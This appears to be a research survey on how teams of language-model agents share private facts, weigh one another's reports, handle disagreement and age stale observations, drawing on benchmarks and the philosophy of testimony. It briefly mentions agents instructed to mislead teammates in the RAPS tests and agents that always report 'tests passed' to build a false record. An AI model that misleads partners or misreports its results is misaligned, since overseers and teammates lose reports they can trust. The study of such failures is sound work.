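Liu, Yang and colleagues (2026) conclude in *Silo-Bench* that the main difficulty comes after the exchange, because agents communicate competently but fail to combine what they receive. The researchers divided the data for 30 computing tasks among teams of 2 to 100 agents. An easy task was to find the largest number across all the agents' lists, and a hard one was for every agent to produce the complete sorted list. DeepSeek-V3.1 succeeded 36.9% of the time on average, GPT-OSS-120B 16.9% and Qwen3-Next-80B 8.2%. The agents still organised themselves sensibly. For example, nearly all of them sent their results to a single agent when they had to find the largest number.

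Their own breakdown of failures is more mixed. They examined about 300 runs and put some of them in more than one category. In 86 runs, agents received all the data but calculated wrongly, in one case giving 619 instead of 620. In 90 runs, agents finished with different answers. The most common failure, in 112 runs, was in gathering facts rather than combining them. Agents submitted an answer before hearing from enough of the others, and one stopped after contacting 28 of 100.

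Liu and colleagues also note that DeepSeek-V3.1 earned 88.0% of the partial credit on the easiest tasks but got only 62.0% of answers exactly right, which they take as a sign that the agents had nearly all the information. However, these tasks give partial credit for answers close to the right one, and an agent can come close without having all the data. The decline in larger teams is also not entirely due to teamwork, because the amount of data grew with the number of agents. Even a single GPT-OSS-120B agent with all the data fell from 96.7% to 20.0% on the easiest tasks as the data grew.

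Imel and colleagues provide cleaner evidence that agents can misuse facts they have. They scripted discussions so that every fact came up, then had a separate model decide from notes. In one task, a hospital chooses a scanner supplier on price, electrical safety and speed of repair. Five facts support the best supplier, three true but misleading facts favour a rival, and four are irrelevant. The notes listed each fact after labels for the agents who had stated it. When the supporting facts were private and the misleading ones shared, DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash chose correctly from complete notes 72.8% of the time with the labels and 97.2% of the time without them. The model had given extra weight to facts that four agents stated, although all four had received the same fact from the experimenters.

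Shortening the notes caused further errors. Imel and colleagues cut them to roughly 60% of their full length and compared rules for what to keep. For two small models, Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B, keeping the facts that the fewest agents had stated gave about 97% accuracy in the hidden profile. When the misleading facts were private and the supporting ones shared, the same rule gave about 20% accuracy. Averaged over all arrangements, it was no better than keeping facts at random. Keeping the facts relevant to the hospital's criteria worked better on average, but in the hidden profile it was at least 20 points less accurate than keeping the rarest facts, because the misleading facts were relevant too. Accuracy depended mainly on the balance of evidence left in the notes. A designer who must shorten notes should therefore check that they keep the evidence for and against each option in proportion.

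In unscripted discussions, however, agents rarely shared their private facts, so notes taken afterward would miss them. In Imel and colleagues' runs of the HiddenBench tasks, DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash agents stated only 1.7% of private facts in full. That count misses paraphrases, but the decisions were also poor. The model chose correctly 35.9% of the time with no notes at all, but only 25.6% of the time after reading the whole transcript, because the discussion had repeated the misleading facts.

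Differences between the tasks explain much of the disagreement between these studies. In HiddenBench, an agent has no indication that the others lack one of its facts, and once the agents have shared their facts, they need only a few short inferences to reach the answer. In Silo-Bench, every agent knows that the others have the rest of the data, but the answer requires exact calculation over many messages.

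Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Agents for Deliberative Collaboration*, found that even the same model performed very differently across tasks. Two GPT-5.1 agents planned a menu, each knowing different things about the ingredients and the guests. When their information was numerical, the pair scored 95.6 out of 100, almost the same as a single agent with all of it (96.7). When they had partial descriptions of the guests' tastes in ordinary language, the pair scored 56.0 and the single agent 90.7. An agent can easily see what its partner needs when the information is numerical, but this is harder to judge from verbal descriptions that overlap and leave things out.

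### Procedures that bring private facts out

If the private facts are few and short, software should send them all. *When Do Institutions Beat Intelligence?* (Han, 2026) shows how closely accuracy can follow the share of facts that get through. Han gave several workers clue cards, each of which ruled out some of 12 possible answers. The workers copied their cards into a fixed format, and software checked the copies and put them in one table for a final agent. When the table contained 36% of the decisive clues on average, the final agent was right 26% of the time. At 76% it was right 96% of the time, and with every clue it was always right. Llama 3.1 8B with the full table beat the much larger Llama 3.3 70B without a table by 58 points.

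When there is too much to send, agents have to select. Li and colleagues tested a two-stage procedure for this:

1. *Exchange.* For two rounds, each agent shares one or two facts that bear on the decision and gives one reason why the leading option may be wrong.
2. *Decide.* Each agent summarises the strongest evidence and the remaining uncertainty, and then votes.

On the same 18 tasks, this raised GPT-4.1's score from 3.7% to 80.0%, Gemini-2.5-Flash's from 17.3% to 72.7% and Gemini-2.5-Flash-Lite's from 4.3% to 74.3%. When agents are asked for a reason against the leading option, they can use facts that seem minor. In the evacuation task, an agent looking for a problem with West City is more likely to mention the river.

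But choosing which facts to share was easy in this test. A HiddenBench agent has about five facts on average, one of them private, so in two rounds it can state up to four of the five. The result doesn't show that an agent could pick the one important fact out of hundreds. The same instruction also doesn't work for every model. When Imel and colleagues asked agents to state their evidence before recommending anything, accuracy from the transcript rose by 25 points for Llama-3.1-8B but didn't change detectably for Qwen2.5-7B.

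An agent can more easily choose which facts to share when it knows which ones the others lack. In many teams, software already records which agent opened which file or made which tool call, so it can mark in each agent's instructions the facts that only that agent has. Where the software can't do this, each agent can list what it learned from its own tools and assume the others may not know it.

Agents should also ask specific questions about the facts they need to complete their own. The agent that knows about the dam should ask how high the river is at the bridge. That question is far more likely to bring out the missing fact than asking whether anyone has something to add. Li and colleagues did not test such questions separately.

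Babu and colleagues automated the choice of what to ask and whom. After each message in their system, Consilience, every agent gives a probability for each option. A controller uses these and the transcript to track how uncertain the group is, how much its members disagree, how long the discussion has run and whether the latest message added a fact or repeated old ones. It then makes one of four requests:

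- a challenge to the leading option, from the agent whose view differs most from the group's
- an explanation of the disagreement, also from that agent
- one new fact, from the agent that has spoken least
- brief evidence that supports or rules out an option, also from the agent that has spoken least.

Simple fixed rules for choosing the request gave an average accuracy of 84.3% on HiddenBench across 15 models, compared with 28.5% for groups taking turns and 73.1% for agents with all the facts but no discussion. DeepSeek-V4-Pro rose from 43.1% to 100%. The smallest model, Qwen3-0.6B, reached 37.4%, about the same as when it had all the facts. A more elaborate version tries out the possible requests before each turn and replaces poor choices. Across the 12 models tested both ways, this extra computation raised average accuracy only slightly, from 82% to 83%.

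The comparison with turn-taking probably overstates what the controller contributes. Consilience's prompts list each agent's private facts under their own heading and include an instruction to share useful evidence, while HiddenBench's standard prompts mix private and shared facts. Some of the gain may come from the heading alone. In a test that removed one kind of request at a time, average accuracy never fell by as much as 5 points, which is consistent with that explanation. Marking the private facts is therefore worth trying before building a controller.

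### Recognising the failure in a transcript

In a failing group, agents agree early and repeat what everyone already knew. Li and colleagues quote an agent running a weaker model that said "I agree—let's choose East Town" before the private facts had come up. Agents running stronger models acknowledge new information, as in "Your point about the dam is new to me", ask for missing facts, and give reasons when they disagree. Confidence that grows without new evidence is another warning sign. Consilience flags a discussion if, in the early rounds, the average probability of one option passes 70% while the latest message adds little.

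Listing each agent's private facts and counting how many appear in any message is more informative than looking at how active the agents were. In Silo-Bench, for example, agents checked their work in more than 95% of runs, whether or not they succeeded. The designer can also give one fresh copy of the model all the facts and another only the transcript. Suppose the model succeeds with the facts but fails with the transcript. If facts are missing from the transcript, the agents failed to share them. If the facts are all there, the model is weighing or combining them badly.

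In the loading door case, only B knows how old its reading is, and only C knows where its report came from. In an open discussion, B and C would both say that the door is closed, and A might defer to them without either fact coming up. Asking every agent when and how it last observed the door would bring out both facts.

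## How far to believe another agent's report

An agent that receives a report usually can't repeat the observation behind it, so it has to decide how much weight the report deserves. Philosophers discuss this problem as one of *testimony*, their term for anything one person tells another. They mainly disagree about whether a hearer needs a reason to trust the speaker or may trust the speaker until a reason for doubt appears.

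### Whether a hearer needs reasons to trust

David Hume thought that hearers need reasons to believe a report. In 1748 he wrote that our confidence in reports comes from "no other principle than our observation of the veracity of human testimony" (quoted in the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemology of Testimony*). On this view, a hearer has seen that reports usually match the facts and infers that the present one probably does too. Philosophers call this position *reductionism* because it reduces trust in testimony to perception, memory and inference.

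Thomas Reid replied in 1764 that, if so, trust would be weakest in childhood and grow with experience, whereas young children trust the most. He concluded that people have a natural disposition to believe others, which experience later restrains. His modern followers, the *non-reductionists*, hold that a hearer may believe a report unless she has a *defeater*, a reason to think that the report is false or its source unreliable. Reid's observation explains how trust begins, but it doesn't show that trust is reasonable. To show that, he relied on a second natural disposition, people's tendency to tell the truth.

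The non-reductionist C. A. J. Coady attacked Hume's position in 1992. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemological Problems of Testimony* sets out two of his objections. First, a hearer who checks Alice's reports by asking Bill must then check Bill, and so either goes in a circle or never finishes. Second, nobody has time to check more than a tiny share of what they have heard about history, medicine or biology. Coady also argued that we could not understand a language unless most reports in it were true. That argument may support trusting a community of speakers as a whole, but an individual speaker can be understood and still be wrong most of the time.

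Elizabeth Fricker thinks testimony is too mixed to have one general level of reliability. Friends are reliable about their own taste in music but may be much less reliable about politics. Under her *local* reductionism, a hearer needs reasons to trust this speaker, on this subject, on this occasion. Critics object that a traveller who asks a stranger the way to a hotel seems right to believe the answer, despite knowing almost nothing about the stranger. They also cite experiments in which people were poor at detecting lies from a speaker's behaviour. In *Unreliable Testimony*, Fricker answers that these experiments leave out the background knowledge people use in everyday life to judge who is likely to be honest and competent.

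Non-reductionists face the opposite charge, that they permit gullibility. Jennifer Lackey imagines someone finding a diary dropped by aliens. It appears to be in English and says that tigers ate some of the writer's friends. The finder has no reason to doubt the report, but also no reason to think that the writer was sincere or that the words have their English meanings. Lackey concludes that a hearer needs some positive reason to believe a report. Sanford Goldberg and David Henderson reply that a non-reductionist can also require hearers to stay alert for defeaters. This brings their view so close to Fricker's that the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy suggests the remaining dispute may be about labels.

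On Lackey's view, a hearer has good grounds for believing a report only if the speaker is reliable and the hearer has enough reason that relying on the speaker isn't irrational. Critics of similar views object that two traffic reports can look equally good to a driver when only one comes from a reliable source. It seems odd that the driver should have good grounds for believing only that one.

The designer of a team of agents can meet both of Lackey's conditions by testing each agent and giving the others the results. Coady's objections have less force here, because the designer can check thousands of an agent's answers against known ones without asking another agent. Fricker's point that reliability varies by subject still applies. Her mechanic is reliable about her car but hopeless with driving directions, and a language model may be accurate at reading logs but poor at estimating costs.

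Fricker also explains why a test result may not carry over to new surroundings. For a hearer's trust to be reliable in her sense, the hearer must have a filter that would catch every false report the hearer might easily meet. Whether a filter is good enough therefore depends on which reports the hearer might easily meet. An agent that accepts everything from its teammates may do well while they relay only readings from tested instruments, but badly once one of them starts to relay web pages. The filter doesn't have to be conscious reasoning, so it can be a software check.

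### Whether a language model can testify

These arguments were about people. *AI-Testimony, Conversational AIs, and Our Anthropocentric Theory of Testimony* (Freiman, 2024) finds that standard theories exclude machines for three reasons: machines have no intentions, nobody can hold them responsible, and people can rely on them but not trust them in the full sense. Fricker, for example, calls recorded station announcements "fake testimony", though she accepts that a passenger can have good grounds for believing them. *Reliabilism and the Testimony of Robots* (Wheeler, 2020) argues that at least some robots can testify. *The Turk Is Mechanical, and Yet He Plays*, a master's thesis, proposes treating AI systems as if they were testifiers, as a scientist uses a model, without claiming that they are.

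In *The Testimony Gap*, Sparrow and Flenady (2025) draw the strongest conclusion from the exclusion, that a machine's outputs can justify a belief only where one or more people accept responsibility for them. They start from the philosopher Robert Brandom's view that asserting a claim is an act that commits the speaker to defend it with reasons and behave accordingly. A two-year-old who announces that the house is on fire and then carries on playing hasn't asserted it. Nobody can hold a machine responsible for what it does, so on this view a machine cannot assert anything either.

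The argument is persuasive about responsibility but less so about evidence. Two of Lackey's cases, described in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, suggest that a report can support a belief without a committed speaker. In one, a teacher who rejects evolution teaches it accurately from the textbook, and her pupils seem to learn the facts. In the other, a friend tells you that a shop is open, and an eavesdropper overhears. The friend has given an assurance only to you, but the eavesdropper seems to have equally good grounds for believing that the shop is open. An agent that reads another agent's log is in the eavesdropper's position. *Cooperative Speech, Semantic Competence, and AI* (2025) likewise allows that AI systems can transmit knowledge even if they don't make assertions.

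A hearer could treat a language model as an instrument. *The Inconsistency Critique* (2026) distinguishes instruments from informants: we check whether a thermometer is calibrated, not whether it is honest. But a language model agent isn't quite like a thermometer, because another agent can ask it when it looked and what it saw, and because it may mislead deliberately, which a later section covers. It also lacks a person's usual incentive to be careful. The forum post *LLM-generated text is not testimony* says that people who make public assertions should stake some reputation on them. An agent that keeps no memory between tasks has no reputation to protect unless the system keeps a record for it.

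Agents should treat a model's reports from memory with more caution than its reports from a tool. *Grounding Without Corrective Control* (2026) argues that a model trained on text learns from human testimony but lacks a human witness's standing. The paper predicts that training preserves the general patterns of a practice more consistently than who said something, where it came from and what later cast doubt on it. If so, a model may be a good source on how loading doors usually fail but a poor one on who reported a fault at a particular warehouse. Agents should therefore mark each claim as observed or recalled.

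### A report's weight as a likelihood ratio

In probability theory, a report's weight is its likelihood ratio, whether the report comes from a person or a machine. In the door example, A's report favors open by 4 to 1, and B's, when fresh, favors closed by 9 to 1.

A sensor stuck on "closed" sends the same report whether the door is open or closed. Its likelihood ratio is 1, so the report shouldn't change anyone's belief about the door. But if the door is closed 90% of the time, the stuck sensor is still right 90% of the time, the same as B's. You can tell the two apart only by looking at cases where the door was open. An agent that always reports "tests passed" or "no problems found" can build up an impressive record in the same way.

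A designer should keep separate accuracy figures for each true state of the world. Suppose a sensor reports "closed" 95% of the time when the door is closed and 20% of the time when it is open. Its "closed" report favors closed by 0.95/0.20, or about 5 to 1. Its "open" report favors open by 0.80/0.05, or 16 to 1, because the sensor rarely reports "open" when the door is closed. A single overall accuracy figure would hide this difference. A source that is nearly always wrong is also informative, as long as the listener knows it is. If a sensor is right only 10% of the time, whether the door is open or closed, its "open" report favors closed by 9 to 1.

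### When equals disagree

Sometimes a hearer already has a view and learns that an equally reliable agent disagrees. Philosophers call two people *epistemic peers* if they have the same evidence and are equally good at judging it. In David Christensen's 2007 example, two friends with equally good records at mental arithmetic work out each person's share of a restaurant bill, and one gets $43 while the other gets $45. Christensen holds that both should become much less confident and about equally open to either answer, a position called the *equal-weight view*.

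Adam Elga, who defended the view in the same year, supports it with an argument about track records. Suppose I favour my own answer every time my friend and I disagree. After enough disagreements, I would conclude, without having checked any of the answers, that I had been right more often and was the better judge. That conclusion would be absurd, so I had no right to favour my own answer.

Thomas Kelly objects that the equal-weight view ignores the evidence the two people started with. Suppose that evidence supports a probability of 20%, and one person judges it correctly while the other mistakenly arrives at 80%. Splitting the difference would take both to 50%, giving the mistake as much weight as the correct reasoning. Kelly thinks their beliefs should depend on all their evidence, including what they started with and the fact that a peer disagrees. This is the right standard, but a person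 can't always tell whether they are meeting it, because the one who made the mistake also thinks the evidence supports their answer.

Agents can often resolve a disagreement by checking the step on which they differ. Two runs of the same model on the same file are about as close to peers as agents get, and if they disagree about a total, they can check it with a calculator. When no check is available, neither run has a good reason to favour its own answer.

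Neither view fits agents with different evidence without some adjustment. For the two unrelated cameras in the first section, averaging would leave the probability of "open" at 80% instead of raising it to 94%. Averaging also goes wrong when the agents disagree. If A put the probability of "open" at 80% and B, after a fresh reading, put it at 10%, the average would be 45%. Elga's full rule avoids this mistake by having me estimate, before looking, how likely I would be to be right if we disagreed in this way. With an even prior and unrelated errors, A is right and B wrong 8% of the time (0.8 × 0.1), and B is right and A wrong 18% of the time (0.2 × 0.9). So when they disagree, A is right in 8 of 26 cases, or 31%. Multiplying the likelihood ratios gives the same answer.

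Kelly's view needs a different adjustment, because no agent can base its beliefs on the total evidence while another agent holds part of it. The agents have to exchange their observations first. If they still disagree, the disagreement is about reasoning, as with the restaurant bill.

The same distinction helps with agents that know more than the hearer. Linda Zagzebski argues that an authority's word should replace the hearer's own reasons rather than be added to them. Critics reply that a hearer would then have to accept even an outrageous claim from a usually reliable source. Replacing one's own reasons makes sense if the authority has already taken them into account. A specialist agent that has read the whole repository has seen the file its colleague read, but it may not have seen the error message that just appeared on the colleague's screen.

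### Choosing between experts

A lead agent often has to choose between specialists whose work it can't fully judge. In 2001, Alvin Goldman listed five kinds of evidence that a novice can use when two experts disagree: the arguments they give, the agreement of other experts, appraisals of their expertise such as credentials, signs of interest or bias, and their track records. Some of these kinds of evidence work better than others for AI agents.

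An agent's arguments are a much weaker general sign of how much it knows than a human expert's are. Goldman thought that a novice who can't follow the technical details may still notice which expert answers objections quickly and smoothly. But language models write fluent answers whether or not they are right, so fluency is weak evidence of which of two agents knows more. Some of their arguments are easier to check than a human expert's, though, because the lead agent can run the code, search the file for a quoted sentence or have a proof checked by computer.

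The agreement of other experts adds little evidence if they all follow a common source. Goldman gives the example of a guru whose followers believe whatever the guru says, so the number of followers who agree adds no evidence. Agreement among several copies of one model can be similarly uninformative, as a later section explains.

Test scores serve as an agent's credentials. They are useful if the tests resemble the present job, but a high score in mathematics is weak evidence that an agent will notice an out-of-date price. An agent's instructions can bias it, as a salary or career can bias a person. The lead agent should give less weight to an argument for an option if the agent making it was told to argue for that option, and should be wary of any agent's verdict on its own work.

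Track records are the most useful of the five. Goldman pointed out that a novice who can't follow an astronomer's calculations can still see whether the predicted eclipse takes place. Software can log every prediction an agent makes and compare it with what happened, which few people have done for a human adviser. But an agent's record becomes less relevant when its model, instructions or tools change.

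### Learning reliability from a track record

Suppose the team has checked 20 of an agent's reports and found 18 right. The raw rate is 90%, but with so few cases, luck may have affected it. A *Beta distribution* shows how probable each possible level of accuracy is. It has two parameters, a and b, and its average is a/(a+b). A designer who knows nothing about the agent's accuracy can start with both set to 1, which makes every level equally probable. Each right report then adds 1 to a, and each wrong one adds 1 to b.

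After 18 right and 2 wrong reports, the distribution for the agent's accuracy is Beta(19, 3), which has an average of 19/22, or 86%, and a standard deviation of about 7 percentage points. If 180 of 200 reports had been right, the average would be close to 90% and the standard deviation about 2 points. If the agent is equally accurate whichever state is true, the likelihood ratio of its next report is a/b, the ratio of the distribution's two parameters. That is about 6.3 to 1 after the short record and 8.6 to 1 after the long one.

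Hume and Reid's dispute corresponds here to the choice of starting values for a and b. If both start at 1, a new agent's report has a likelihood ratio of 1, so nobody should act on it until some checks have come in. If they start at 8 and 2, the ratio is 4. After the same 20 checks, the two starting points lead to ratios of 6.3 and 6.5, so the choice hardly matters for an agent with a record. Hume could also accept starting values of 8 and 2 if they came from the records of similar agents on similar work.

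The team should check a random sample of the agent's reports. If it checks only the ones that look suspicious, the agent will seem less reliable than it is.

An agent's reliability can also change. *Towards Adaptive, Scalable, and Robust Coordination of LLM Agents* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes a system, RAPS, that lets old evidence fade. Every agent keeps two such counts for each of its peers and multiplies both by a factor λ before adding a new result. With λ = 0.9, the counts never add up to more than about 10, so the record mostly reflects the latest ten or so reports. If an agent with a long perfect record then makes three mistakes in a row, its estimated accuracy falls to about 73%. Without fading, an agent that made the same three mistakes after 100 right answers would still be rated at 96%.

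Fading also shrinks the starting values. After 50 right answers in a row, the count of wrong ones has fallen to about 0.005 and a/b is almost 2,000, far more than 50 reports can justify. This does little harm in RAPS, which uses the counts only to decide which agents should receive messages. A designer who wants likelihood ratios from them should keep both counts at 1 or above.

RAPS agents also ask others about a peer's record. They give these second-hand accounts less weight, and accept one if it is close to what they already believe or comes from a trusted witness. In the published formulas, the first count goes up with each fault, so the average measures unreliability. The rule for trusted witnesses requires a high average, so it would admit the least trustworthy ones and must be reversed by anyone copying the formulas.

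On MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, a RAPS team with two truthful agents and three instructed to mislead answered 83.0% of questions correctly, compared with 33.3% without the reputation records. But one ordinary agent working alone scored 81.7%, so the records mainly allowed the team to ignore the bad agents. The records were based on another copy of the same model judging whether each message looked sound, rather than on known answers. That judge can identify a bad source only on subjects where it can recognise a bad answer, but an agent most needs a source's track record when it can't judge the answer itself.

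A more general method weights each source by its past losses. Papamarkou, Alquier and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic AI Orchestration Should Be Bayes-Consistent*, propose a controller that updates its belief after each message as follows:

new odds = old odds × (likelihood ratio)^α

The exponent α is the source's reliability weight. At α = 1 the report is taken at face value, and at α = 0 it is ignored. With α = 0.5, a report that would count as 99 to 1 at face value counts as about 10 to 1. One way to set the weights is to make each source's weight proportional to e^(−βL), where L is the source's total log loss on past tasks and β controls how sharply the weight falls as L increases.

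The two door devices show why a designer must be careful with this rule. Suppose each has made 20 reports at its usual confidence and been right as often as that confidence implies. The camera's total loss is 10.0 and the sensor's is 6.5. If β is 1 and the weights must add up to 1, the sensor gets 0.97 and the camera 0.03. The camera's 4 to 1 then shrinks to 1.04 to 1, even though the camera is perfectly calibrated and 4 to 1 was already correct. The rule also penalises sources for reporting more often, because losses add up. A second sensor that was just as good but had made 40 reports would get less than a hundredth of the first one's weight.

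Using average losses on the same test questions would remove the second problem. For the first, it is better to learn each source's likelihood ratio from its record and lower α only for a good reason. Papamarkou and colleagues describe α as a correction for sources that are noisy, badly calibrated or dependent on one another, separate from the evidence in the message.

### How well language models judge their partners

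What an agent should do with a partner's report depends on more than the partner's reliability. A reliable report may still be worth checking if a mistake would do serious harm, and an unreliable one may not be if the answer couldn't change the decision. *Can LLMs Trust Appropriately?* (Chu and Huang, 2026) tests whether language models make such decisions well. In each of its 324 scenarios, a model works with imperfect partners and makes three decisions in a row, such as whether to delegate a job, check the result, help the partner or take over. The instructions gave the probabilities and costs, so the researchers could calculate the option with the lowest expected cost at every step.

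In 15 of the scenarios, the best first choice had a slightly worse immediate result but revealed something about a partner that was useful later. The table shows how often seven models made all three decisions correctly, and how often they made that first choice.

| Model | All three decisions correct | Best first choice when learning paid off |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 96.9% | 15 of 15 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 81.5% | 12 of 15 |
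| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 77.8% | 9 of 15 |
| GPT-6 Luna | 74.7% | 12 of 15 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 62.3% | 1 of 15 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 58.3% | 0 of 15 |
| Qwen3.8 27B | 56.5% | 3 of 15 |

Most models noticed evidence about their partners but often responded to it wrongly. The cases in each of 36 pairs differed only in what had happened earlier or how the partner behaved. Claude Sonnet 5 correctly changed or kept its choice in all 36 pairs, but it made the best choice in both cases in only 86.1% of them. In one pair, the best policy was to keep the basic contract after a partner's success and switch to a performance contract after a failure. Sonnet and Gemini chose the performance contract after a success and an even more expensive guarantee after a failure.

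The models also bought too many tests. In 32 scenarios the best choice was to start work without testing either of two partners, yet Sonnet paid for a test in 29 of them and Gemini in 26. Of the 108 unneeded tests that the seven models bought, 61 had no value because no result could have led to a better decision. The others had some value but cost more than they were worth. In one scenario, six models paid 0.30 for a test that reduced the expected loss by only 0.046. Skipping worthwhile tests was less common. Haiku skipped 8 of 42, and Qwen skipped 5.

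The same models overlooked information they could have gained from ordinary work. In one scenario, two advisers each propose a shipping route. Reserving both routes costs slightly less in the first round than relying on one adviser (1.837 compared with 1.860), but it shows only whether at least one route worked. Relying on one adviser shows whether that adviser was right, and over three rounds it costs less, at 8.681 compared with 9.282. Sonnet and Haiku each reserved both routes. In seven matched pairs of scenarios, Sonnet always bought the useful information when it came as an audit but always passed it up when it came from how the work was divided.

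The models still made mistakes when they were told exactly how reliable their partners were. In 24 of the scenarios, the researchers gave them the correct probabilities, calculated from everything the model had seen. GPT-6 Luna then corrected four of its six mistakes but got three decisions wrong that it had previously got right. Haiku corrected six of its eight mistakes but made five new ones. So part of the difficulty was working out what followed from the probabilities.

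GPT-5.6 Sol's near-perfect score shows that a language model can make these decisions well when given the rules and costs. Real partners don't state how likely they are to be right, so the benchmark is weaker evidence of whether a model can estimate reliability from ordinary messages. Weaker models need more than reliability figures, so software should also calculate the expected cost of each option, taking into account what the team would learn from it. Chu and Huang suggest testing this kind of support and counting both the mistakes it corrects and the new ones it causes.

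## Allowing for reports that are out of date

An agent's track record shows how often its reports are right at the time it makes them. Agent B's sensor has a good record, but B read it ten minutes ago, and someone may have opened the loading door since then. To use B's report, the team has to estimate how likely that is.

### Whether the belief was wrong or the world changed

Logicians distinguish *revision*, in which an agent learns more about a world that has stayed the same, from *update*, in which it changes its beliefs to match a world that has changed. In *On the difference between updating a knowledge base and revising it*, Katsuno and Mendelzon (1992) argued that no single set of rules suits both, because the same new fact can lead to different conclusions in each case.

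Suppose a warehouse has an east door and a west door, and the agents know that exactly one is open but not which. They receive the message "The east door is closed." If the sender looked at the door, the west door must be open. But if the sender is a robot that had orders to make sure the east door was closed, it may have closed the only open door, so the chance that the west door is open is still 50%.

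In Katsuno and Mendelzon's example, either a book or a magazine is on a table, but not both, and a robot is ordered to put the book on the floor. *Relevance in Belief Update* (Aravanis, 2021) shows how the standard rules for revision go wrong here. They keep only the possibilities that fit the new fact that the book is on the floor, which leaves only the one with the magazine on the table. An observer who started with no idea where the magazine was would now be certain, just because the robot carried out its order about the book. An update instead works out what each possibility would turn into, so both items are now on the floor if the book was on the table, and nothing has changed if the magazine was.

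Katsuno and Mendelzon's rules for update don't fully exclude the absurd answer. They require each possibility to change into the closest one that fits the new fact, but they don't define "closest". Aravanis proves that some definitions still lead to the conclusion that the magazine is on the table, and adds a requirement that a change not alter unrelated facts.

*A Knowledge-Based Framework for Belief Change, Part II* (1994) adds that this kind of update depends on strong assumptions that may limit its use in AI. An agent often can't tell whether it should revise or update. If A's camera shows the door open after B's sensor showed it closed, the door may have opened, or one of the devices may be wrong. A probabilistic calculation can allow for both possibilities. Agents can also help by saying in each report whether they observed the state or caused it.

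### How a report loses weight with age

Suppose that the loading door changes state, from open to closed or back, with a probability of 5% each minute. A right report stays right unless the door changes, and a wrong report becomes right if it does. If r is the probability that a report matches the door now, the probability a minute later is

0.95r + 0.05(1 − r) = 0.5 + 0.9(r − 0.5)

Each minute therefore removes a tenth of the report's advantage over a coin toss. B's reading was 90% reliable at first, an advantage of 40 percentage points. After ten minutes its reliability is

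0.5 + 0.4 × 0.9¹⁰ ≈ 0.64

B's reading favoured closed by 9 to 1 when it was fresh, but now that it is ten minutes old, it favours closed by only about 1.8 to 1. A's camera favours open by 4 to 1, which outweighs the old reading but would not outweigh a fresh one.

If a fact has probability c of changing in each time step and a report starts with reliability r₀, the report's reliability after t steps is 0.5 + (r₀ − 0.5)(1 − 2c)ᵗ. The table applies this formula to three yes-or-no facts, using made-up rates of change and a report that was 90% reliable when new.

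| Fact | Chance of a change each minute | After 10 minutes | After 2 hours | After a day |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whether the loading door is open | 5% | 64% | 50% | 50% |
| Whether a web service is running | 0.1% | 89% | 81% | 52% |
| Whether the warehouse has a second door | One in a million | 90% | 90% | 90% |

A single expiry time for all reports would either keep useless door readings or throw away good information about the building. Even for one fact, a wrong estimate of how often it changes can reverse a decision. Suppose the team assumes a door has a 5% chance of changing each minute when the true chance is 0.5%. B's old reading is then still 86% reliable, or odds of about 6 to 1, and should outweigh A's camera, but the team trusts the camera instead. If the team makes the opposite mistake, it trusts B's old reading when it should give the camera more weight.

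A designer can estimate the rate from past readings, but has to allow for changes that cancel out between them. A door with a 5% chance of changing each minute will differ from its state ten minutes earlier only 33% of the time, and dividing that by ten gives a rate of 3.3% a minute, which is too low. Rates also vary. The door may change every few minutes while workers unload trucks and not at all overnight. If the team knows that a truck has arrived since B's reading, that may be a better reason to discount the reading than its age.

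The formula also assumes that the door is open half the time. If it isn't, an old belief should drift toward the share of time the door is open instead of toward 50%. Suppose a closed door opens with a probability of 2% each minute and an open door closes with a probability of 8%, so that it is open 20% of the time. An agent that was 90% sure ten minutes ago that the door was open should now put the chance at 0.2 + 0.7 × 0.9¹⁰, or 44%.

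The agent memory system in *When Does Belief-Based Agent Memory Help?* (Singh, 2026) ages beliefs much as described above, but always toward equal probabilities for every possible value. Singh notes that the tests never exercised this feature, so they provide no evidence about whether it works. In Liao and colleagues' system, an agent is less likely to retrieve an older belief, but the belief's stored probability doesn't change, so a week-old belief has the same probability as on the day the agent stored it.

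### When the latest message is not the latest observation

A common rule for shared records, *last-write-wins*, keeps only the newest entry. It fails when a new message contains an old observation. If C passes on B's reading just after A reports from its camera, C's message is the latest but its observation is ten minutes older than A's. A network delay can have the same effect. Each report should therefore give both the time of observation and the time of sending, and an agent that passes a report on should keep the original observation time.

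Timestamps from different machines may not be comparable. If B's clock runs 15 minutes fast, its ten-minute-old reading will appear five minutes newer than A's fresh one. *Logical clocks*, which Leslie Lamport introduced in 1978, avoid this problem by counting events instead of minutes. Each agent keeps a counter, raises it at every event and attaches its value to every message. An agent that receives a higher number raises its own counter above that number. An event that could have influenced another always has the lower number.

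But a lower number doesn't prove that one event influenced another. A *version vector* can show whether it could have, by keeping a separate count for each agent. One record replaces another if none of its counts is lower and at least one is higher. If each record has a higher count than the other for some agent, the agents wrote them without knowing of each other's changes, and someone has to reconcile them. In the earlier example of the renamed function, version vectors would show that agent A wrote its code without seeing B's change.

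The agents need ordinary clocks even if they also use logical ones. A and B read their devices independently, so version vectors can't show which reading is more recent, and the ageing formula needs a time in minutes. A team should therefore synchronise its machines' clocks and use version vectors for records that agents edit.

### When agents can merge records without coordinating

Agents that keep separate copies of the team's records may receive the same messages in different orders. They can keep their copies consistent through *coordination*, in which they wait for one another, for example to confirm that nobody has anything to add. But coordination is slow, and it stops altogether while an agent that the others need is unreachable. The CALM theorem, short for "consistency as logical monotonicity", identifies when agents can do without it. As Hellerstein and Alvaro (2019) explain in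 *Keeping CALM*, a program can run consistently without coordination if and only if it is *monotonic*, meaning that new input never removes an earlier output:

if S ⊆ T, then P(S) ⊆ P(T)

Here S and T are sets of inputs and P(S) is the program's output for S. *Consistent* means the result doesn't depend on the order in which messages arrive. "Some agent saw the door open today" is a monotonic conclusion because no later message can undo it, but "No agent saw the door open today" is not, because a single late message can undo it.

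Monotonic programs need no coordination because they only accumulate conclusions, so the order of messages makes no difference once they have all arrived. To show that other programs do need coordination, Tom Ameloot and colleagues considered the case where all the data already sits on one machine. A monotonic program can answer immediately, but a program that has to establish that something is absent must still coordinate with the other machines by asking whether they have more data.

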